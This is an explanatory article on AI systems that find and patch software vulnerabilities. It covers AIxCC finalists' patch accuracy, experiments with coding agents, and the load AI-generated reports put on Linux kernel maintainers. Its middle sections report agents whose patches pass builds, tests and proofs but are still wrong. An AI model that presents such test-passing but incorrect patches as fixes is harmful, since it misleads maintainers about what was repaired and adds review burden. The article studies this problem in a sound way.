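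The teams released their code, so new users do not have to pay to develop these systems, though they may still need engineers to run them. Team Atlanta's contest version depends on a large cloud setup, and the team has been preparing a simpler version for a single workstation. Trail of Bits says its system already runs on a laptop.

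## Would the patches and reports serve the people who maintain the software?

Many of the patches and reports would help maintainers, but only after a person had checked them. About half of the patches the finalists submitted were correct, though two of the stronger systems got roughly four in five right. A wrong patch can stop the crash and pass every automated test, so maintainers have to read each one.

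### What the final copied from real maintenance

The organisers modelled each task on an event in a software project. A full scan represented publishing a new release, and a delta scan represented merging a contributor's change. The 13 reports represented the alerts that developers have to sort into real problems and false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers set the points by how much of a developer's time each kind of submission would save or waste. A patch was worth three times as much as a proof because a developer who receives only a proof still has to write the repair. A team could lose 7 points for a wrong bundle because it sends people looking for a connection that doesn't exist.

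The organisers penalised other mistakes only lightly because they wanted to leave the teams room to experiment. A maintainer would probably be less forgiving if half the patches they received were bad.

The organisers also supplied a working build, the harnesses and a clear test of success, which someone in an ordinary project has to create. Even with this help, some systems broke down on libavif, an image library, and on PDFBox, because both differed from the usual OSS-Fuzz setup. The systems would probably have had more trouble with projects that had no such setup.

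The five unscored challenges without harnesses could have tested this. They included OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the core of FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests could have systems write their own harnesses and handle any build process.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

The organisers' automatic checks rebuilt the program, ran its functional tests and replayed every team's proofs. There was also a human review, because these checks could not catch a change in behaviour that no test covered.

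Zhang and colleagues measured how much the automatic steps miss. They gave all 63 planted bugs to two coding agents: Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, and MultiRetrieval, a simple agent from Team Atlanta's system that searches the code and writes a patch. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model also available to the finalists. For each bug, an agent received a working proof, the sanitizer's report and the chain of function calls leading to the crash. It could write up to three patches in each of three runs.

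Claude Code produced patches that passed the build, the tests and the proof for 53 bugs. Two experts then judged that 20 of the 53 were wrong. MultiRetrieval's patches passed the same checks for 57 bugs, and 26 of those patches were wrong. Someone who trusted the automatic checks would have thought that Claude Code had fixed 84% of the bugs, when it had fixed 52%.

Reviewing the patches also cost more than running the agents. Claude Code used about $120 of model time and MultiRetrieval about $222, while the review took a person-week for each agent.

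One of the wrong patches was for libavif. When libavif converts an image to red, green and blue values, the colour of each pixel depends partly on its neighbours. The patch stopped the crash but mishandled those neighbours, so the colours at the edges came out wrong. The image still opened, and the functional tests did not detect the error.

Another patch, for the network proxy shadowsocks-libev, removed one bug but introduced another. The agent added an extra "break", an instruction that makes a program leave a block of code early, so the part of the encoding logic that came after it could no longer run.

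Some mistakes came from misleading evidence. Mongoose, a networking library, has its code both in separate files and in one combined file. The crash reports listed only the separate files, so the agents repaired those and missed the combined one. Hangs were even harder to repair, because a program that never finishes leaves little trace of where it went wrong. Neither the agents nor the finalists correctly repaired four Java bugs that caused infinite loops.

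### How accurate the finalists were

The finalists' accuracy ranged from 23% to 100%, but some of the percentages rest on very few patches. These counts leave out duplicates.

| Team | Patches submitted | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 | 84% |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 | 79% |
| Theori | 63 | 20 | 32% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 14 | 23% |
| Shellphish | 11 | 11 | 100% |
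| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The teams submitted 202 patches, of which 99 were correct. Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain submitted 89 of the 103 wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues found that most of these came in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because the systems wrote many patches in parallel and did not remove duplicates. Only these two teams and Lacrosse built systems that would patch suspected bugs without any proof, which may have lowered their accuracy further.

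All 11 of Shellphish's patches were right, but a system that is right 80% of the time would manage that about once in 12 attempts, so the record is less impressive than it looks. Shellphish was also careful, though. Before submitting each patch, its system fuzzed the repaired program for five minutes to check whether the program still crashed.

Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits provide better evidence because they submitted more patches. Their accuracy was well above the 62% and 54% that Claude Code and MultiRetrieval achieved among patches that passed the automatic checks. The finalists had an advantage in this comparison because they mostly patched bugs they had triggered and could hold back patches they doubted, while the two agents had to try all 63 bugs. Still, the finalists correctly repaired 16 bugs that both agents failed to repair, so choosing easier bugs does not fully explain their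 higher accuracy.

The systems were good at linking their findings. Of 99 bundles, 91 were correct, and seven of the eight failures came from a bad patch rather than a wrong link. The task was fairly easy, since a system had usually written each patch in response to the proof it paired with that patch.

The systems were much less convincing at judging other people's reports. 42-b3yond-6ug's judged 10 of the 13 reports correctly and Shellphish's judged nine, but accepting every report would have scored eight, because eight were true. Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain built systems that could confirm a report but never reject one, so they would be little help to a maintainer with many false alarms.

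### Newer agents on the same bugs

Coding agents have improved since the final. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of coding tool and model on the same 63 bugs, using the latest versions available in February 2026. Each agent received the crashing input and the crash log, and had up to three attempts per bug. The researchers reviewed all 630 resulting patches by hand.

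The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 bugs, or 71%, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier experiment. About 20% of their passing patches were wrong, down from 38%. The weakest combination repaired about 36, and about 40% of its passing patches were wrong. The real improvement may be larger, because the earlier experiment combined three runs and the new one used one. Newer models have come out since February, so 71% is probably too low for current agents.

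The 45 bugs are not directly comparable with the 43 planted bugs that the seven finalists patched in total. The agents in the retest already had a crash to work from, while the finalists had to find each bug first, decide which patches to submit and keep a large system running for six days.

The agents made much the same mistakes as before. Of 145 wrong patches, 55 changed the program's normal behaviour, which was the most common fault. In 38 cases the agent treated the symptom and not the cause, for example by enlarging a buffer when the real error was a miscalculated length. Another 28 patches added a check that was too weak.

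Some of the errors came from misjudging what was safe to trust. In one Wireshark bug, the program relied on a length stated in the network packet, which an attacker can set to anything. Many agents' patches still used that length. For a bug in Log4j, a Java logging library, many agents restricted a dangerous remote lookup feature to certain protocols when they should have turned it off. The expert reviewers disagreed about whether four of the patches were correct.

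Team Atlanta also tried having a model choose among patches from several agents. On bugs where at least one agent had failed, the chosen patches were almost always better overall than any single agent's. Three agents were enough for most of the benefit, but choosing among patches can't help when all of them are wrong.

The newer models might have seen some of the answers in training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training data ended in October 2024, before the final, but the 2026 models are more recent. The full challenge data had still not been released in February 2026, but Stenberg had publicly described the curl bugs in 2025, using the organisers' website. Team Atlanta does not report a check for contamination. Where the organisers had planted a bug by altering working code, the original lines were already public, so every model, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could have seen them in training. The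 many wrong patches suggest that the models were not simply reproducing answers, but contamination could still have raised the scores, and the risk grows as more of the material is published.

### From a generated patch to an accepted one

Outside the contest, a patch succeeds only if the project's maintainers accept it. Maintainers fixed 36 bugs that FuzzingBrain found, but they did not necessarily accept 36 patches, because they can accept a report and write their own fix.

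Projects that want to use the finalists' systems also have to get them running outside the contest's large cloud setups. OSS-CRS, an open-source platform from Georgia Tech, is meant to make such systems easier to run and combine. Team Atlanta has rebuilt the patching agents from its retest, and the tool that chooses among their patches, to run on OSS-CRS.

Trail of Bits built a fully autonomous system for the final, but in a programme called Patch the Planet, its engineers now review every finding from OpenAI's models before a maintainer sees it. They reproduce the problem, check it against the project's documentation, remove duplicates and reassess its severity. OpenAI says its models are very capable of finding and patching vulnerabilities but also produce many false alarms, which can add to maintainers' backlogs. The maintainers decide which patches to use.

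Filtering can remove most AI findings. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

Without such filtering, the work falls on volunteers. Górny (2026), a developer of the Linux distribution Gentoo, writes in *The next circle of security hell* that maintainers have to work out how important each report is and whether the proposed fix is valid or breaks something else. Górny adds that rejecting a doubtful report may not be enough, because the supposed flaw may already have an entry in CVE, the public list of known vulnerabilities, and security scanners will then keep flagging the software until the project changes its code.

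### The Linux kernel run

The difference between generating a patch and getting it accepted is especially clear in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, reports that a system of AI agents validated 948 vulnerabilities in the kernel in one run and generated patches for them. Each flaw would let an ordinary user take full control of the computer. The run cost $1.2 million in model use, roughly $1,280 per vulnerability.

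*ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026), on the Russian site linux.org.ru, reports that the agents examined only about 7% of the kernel's code. It adds that in July 2026 a similar system with an older model had found 166 such flaws for about $514,000, or $3,100 each. The cost per flaw more than halved in about three months.

This was a much harder test of discovery than the AIxCC final, because nobody had planted the flaws and the agents had to show that each one gave an attacker control. In the contest, a crash was enough. The headline patch numbers, however, count different things. The finalists' 43 is the number of planted bugs whose patches passed the organisers' review, while the 948 in OpenAI's announcement is the number of patches the system generated.

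By the end of OpenAI's study, the main version of Linux had fixes for 61 of the vulnerabilities. Another 43 fixes were in preparation, and developers were publicly discussing 299 more. These counts include work by other people who had found the same flaws, so Linux had accepted at most 61 of OpenAI's patches, about 6%. OpenAI had sent the maintainers hundreds of reports and patches, starting with the most serious flaws, and was still checking the rest, so a patch missing from Linux had not necessarily been rejected.

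Maintainers already had a heavy workload. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of CVEs fixed in each Linux kernel release had risen from roughly 500 to nearly 2,000, largely because of AI. In Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, maintainers describe themselves as "completely overwhelmed".

Linux kernel maintainers have responded by changing how people report bugs. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) describes rules that require new reporters to send a single report and wait until someone confirms that it is in good shape before sending more. They must also answer questions within seven days, or the maintainers will probably drop the report. A system that sent 60 patches at once, 46 of them wrong, would do badly under these rules, but the team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain lost only about 8% of its points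 in the final for a record like that.

The rules also treat any bug found with AI as public from the start, because several researchers tend to find the same bug within a day. The reporter posts the fix on a public mailing list and privately sends the maintainers the input that triggers the bug. Public posting also helps with quality, because many parts of the kernel automatically test posted fixes and an automated reviewer called Sashiko examines them. A fix sent privately misses these checks at first.

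Maintainers can also remove buggy code instead of fixing it. When people used language models to report bugs in an old kernel driver called vme_user, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman decided the driver was not worth repairing and removed it. In the AIxCC final, a patch that deleted a working feature would have failed.

Some signs suggest the pressure is easing. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, suggested in November that the flood of AI-prompted patches may have peaked (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked*, 2026). He also credits AI fixes with most of the progress in a recent version of the kernel (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*). In BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports.
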